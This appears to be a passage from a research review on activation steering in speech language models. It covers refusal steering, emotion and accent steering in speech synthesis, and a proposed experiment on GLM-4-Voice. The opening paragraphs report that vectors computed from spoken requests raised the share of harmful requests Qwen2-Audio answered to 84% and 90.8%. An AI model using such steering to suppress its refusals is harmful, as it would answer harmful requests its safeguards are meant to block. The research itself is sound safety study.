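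The large improvement in Qwen2-Audio doesn't generalize to the newer models. In Voxtral-Mini, the decrease from 34.0% to 30.0% is a difference of ten requests, and the balanced score implies that the model refused slightly fewer harmful requests. The two columns can conflict because a language model judged whether an answer was harmful, while refusals were counted by matching phrases such as "I'm sorry".

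Vectors computed from the spoken requests themselves mostly reduced safety. Lin and colleagues computed one such vector by subtracting the average hidden state for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones. Adding it raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2-Audio answered from 51.6% to 84.0%. They conclude that safety steering is not workable in speech hidden states, because harmful and harmless spoken requests lie far apart in every layer.

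A simpler explanation is that the vector from speech may have worked as the formula predicts, but with the wrong sign for causing refusals. Adding it makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one, which models normally answer. D'Incà and colleagues subtract in the opposite order to produce refusals. Repeating the experiment with the opposite sign would test this explanation.

The vector's sign doesn't explain all the results, however. A second vector, computed by subtracting the hidden states for harmful spoken requests the model answered from those for requests it refused, should have encouraged refusals, but it raised the share of harmful requests answered to 90.8% in Qwen2-Audio. In Voxtral-Mini, it lowered the share from 34.0% to 26.8%. The evidence favours the vector with the written refusal in most of these models, but it doesn't show that speech hidden states can't be steered.

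### Emotion and accent

A foreign accent or an angry voice exists only in sound. Text can describe anger or use angry words, but it has no pitch. Researchers have used vectors computed from speech to steer both properties in speech-synthesis models, which generate discrete speech tokens from text.

Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, used CosyVoice2, whose speech tokenizer Step-Audio 2 shares. It has a language model with 24 layers that generates speech tokens and a decoder that turns them into sound. For each emotion e, the researchers subtracted the average for neutral speech from the average for emotional speech to get a vector v_e. They also mixed emotions by adding the vectors in chosen proportions p_e:

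v_mix = Σ_e p_e v_e.

On the CREMA-D recordings, an emotion classifier gave the intended emotions an average probability of 6.5% without steering. Steering the language model raised this to 14.9%, and steering the decoder to 16.0%. The effect is modest, but steering the language model left the speaker's voice almost unchanged. Its similarity to the reference voice went from 0.871 to 0.870, while steering the decoder lowered it to 0.807. Wang and colleagues also found that linear probes for emotion carried over to new speakers better in the language model than in the decoder. So, at least in CosyVoice2, the layers that generate speech tokens have directions for emotion that are fairly independent of the speaker.

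Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, removed a Chinese accent from the English speech of Qwen3-TTS, which imitates a reference recording. They subtracted the average for speech with a native American accent from the average for Chinese-accented speech. Because each speaker has only one accent, such a vector could also capture who is speaking, so they randomly altered the pitch and resonance of many reference recordings before computing it. During generation, they subtracted the vector and restored the hidden state's original length:

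h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖.

Yang and Hansen steered the model only at generated speech positions. Steering at layer 15 of the 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the share of sentences that a classifier judged to have an American accent from 1.1% to 88.7%. The word error rate fell from 3.40% to 2.24%, but similarity to the reference voice fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Yang and Hansen estimate that the change of accent itself accounts for about a quarter of this drop in similarity. On recordings from a different collection of speakers, the share with an American accent rose from 0% to 48.9%. Middle layers gave the best balance between changing the accent and keeping the voice.

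Text is probably the wrong source of vectors for these properties. A vector computed from angry and neutral texts would mainly separate angry words from neutral ones. A speech-synthesis model is given its words, but GLM-4-Voice generates its own, so the vector could make it produce angry words in a calm voice. Also, if the tokenizer's speech codes don't distinguish an angry voice from a calm one, no change to the language model's hidden states can make the voice angrier.

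### What alternating output implies for a text vector

The architecture of a model that alternates text and speech allows some inferences about how a text vector would act in it. Suppose a researcher adds αv at the text positions T of GLM-4-Voice's answer after layer ℓ. The hidden states at the speech positions after layer ℓ stay the same. The vector can first reach a speech position s in the next layer, through attention. If a_sj is the share of attention that one attention head gives from s to position j, and M is the matrix it applies to what it reads there, the change is roughly

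Δh(s, ℓ+1) ≈ α ( Σ_{j in T, j < s} a_sj ) M v.

This ignores normalization and any change in attention. A head that gives 20% of its attention to the steered text passes on a fifth of the vector, and M may change the vector's direction. Steering can also affect speech through the tokens. If it changes the written answer, the model will probably voice the new words, even if the vector has no direct effect on speech. So a changed spoken answer alone doesn't show that text and speech positions share a direction.

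Adding the vector at every position of the answer would put most of the additions at speech positions, since about four fifths of GLM-4-Voice's output tokens are speech. But those additions may not account for most of the effect on the answer, because the early-exit results suggest that a change at a text position can do more damage. An experiment that only steers all positions together wouldn't separate the effects of the speech and text additions.

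The layer matters as well. After the last layer, adding αv changes the score of vocabulary entry x by approximately

Δscore(x) = α w_x · v,

where w_x is that entry's row in the output matrix. A vector computed from text could favour some text tokens over others while changing the scores of all speech codes by about the same amount. The relative probabilities of the speech codes would then stay the same. At a speech position, the vector would either change nothing audible or, if strong enough, make the model produce a text token in the middle of speech.

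A text vector is therefore more likely to work if it is added before the layers where the model returns to speech tokens. In SIMS-Llama, these are the last three layers. The corresponding layers in GLM-4-Voice are unknown, so an experiment would have to try adding the vector at several different layers.

### A position-by-position test on GLM-4-Voice

An experiment could compare steering GLM-4-Voice's answers at text positions only, speech positions only and all positions. A suitable property to steer would be how positive an answer sounds, since this can vary from the first sentence to the last. Refusal would be a poor choice because the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses, and its first text block comes before any speech, so speech-only steering would come too late. The model could receive 300 spoken requests such as "Describe a walk through a city in the rain".

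The vector would come from text alone. The researcher has the model process written requests with positive and negative written answers, averages the hidden states over the answers' text positions, and subtracts the negative average. To make the strength comparable across token types, each addition could be the same fraction c of the typical length of a hidden state:

h′(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) + c · n(type of i, ℓ) · v / ‖v‖,

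where n is the average length for text or speech positions at that layer. The positions of the spoken question stay unedited in every condition, so that the model's understanding of the request doesn't change.

A text classifier then scores the written answer and a transcript of the audio. W is the share of written answers it judges positive, and S is the share of transcripts it judges positive. Agreement is measured by the word error rate between the written answer and the transcript, which is about 4% for GLM-4-Voice without any edit. The table shows the results we would expect from the architecture in each condition.

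| Positions steered | Written answer (W) | Spoken answer (S) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | about 4% of words differ |
| Text only | more positive | follows the text | nearly unchanged |
| Speech only, vector ineffective | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Speech only, vector affects words | may change after the first block | more positive than the text | worse |
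| Speech only, vector acts as noise | little change | unclear speech, no consistent shift | worse |
| All | more positive | at least follows the text | depends on the speech positions |

Speech-only steering can change the written answer because the second text block comes after the first speech block and can attend to it. A second run should therefore fix the written answer to what the model wrote without steering. If S still rises, the vector has changed the spoken words directly. If S doesn't rise, the vector may still be able to steer speech in general, because the model has learned to read its text aloud and may follow the text despite the steering. Hiding the text from the speech positions, the control already proposed for copied words, would remove that constraint.

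Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much any edit of that size disturbs the output. Speech positions far outnumber text positions, so the researcher should also steer only as many speech positions as there are text positions, chosen at random. The researcher could also compare the text vector with one computed at the speech positions of positive and negative spoken answers. If this vector changed the speech and the text vector didn't, speech positions would be steerable, but along a different direction from text.

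With 300 requests, a share near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the test could detect a change of ten points but not one of two or three. Listeners or an emotion classifier should also rate the voice, with the written answer held fixed. If a text vector makes the voice sound happier without changing the words, then a direction learned from positive words also affects how the model speaks.
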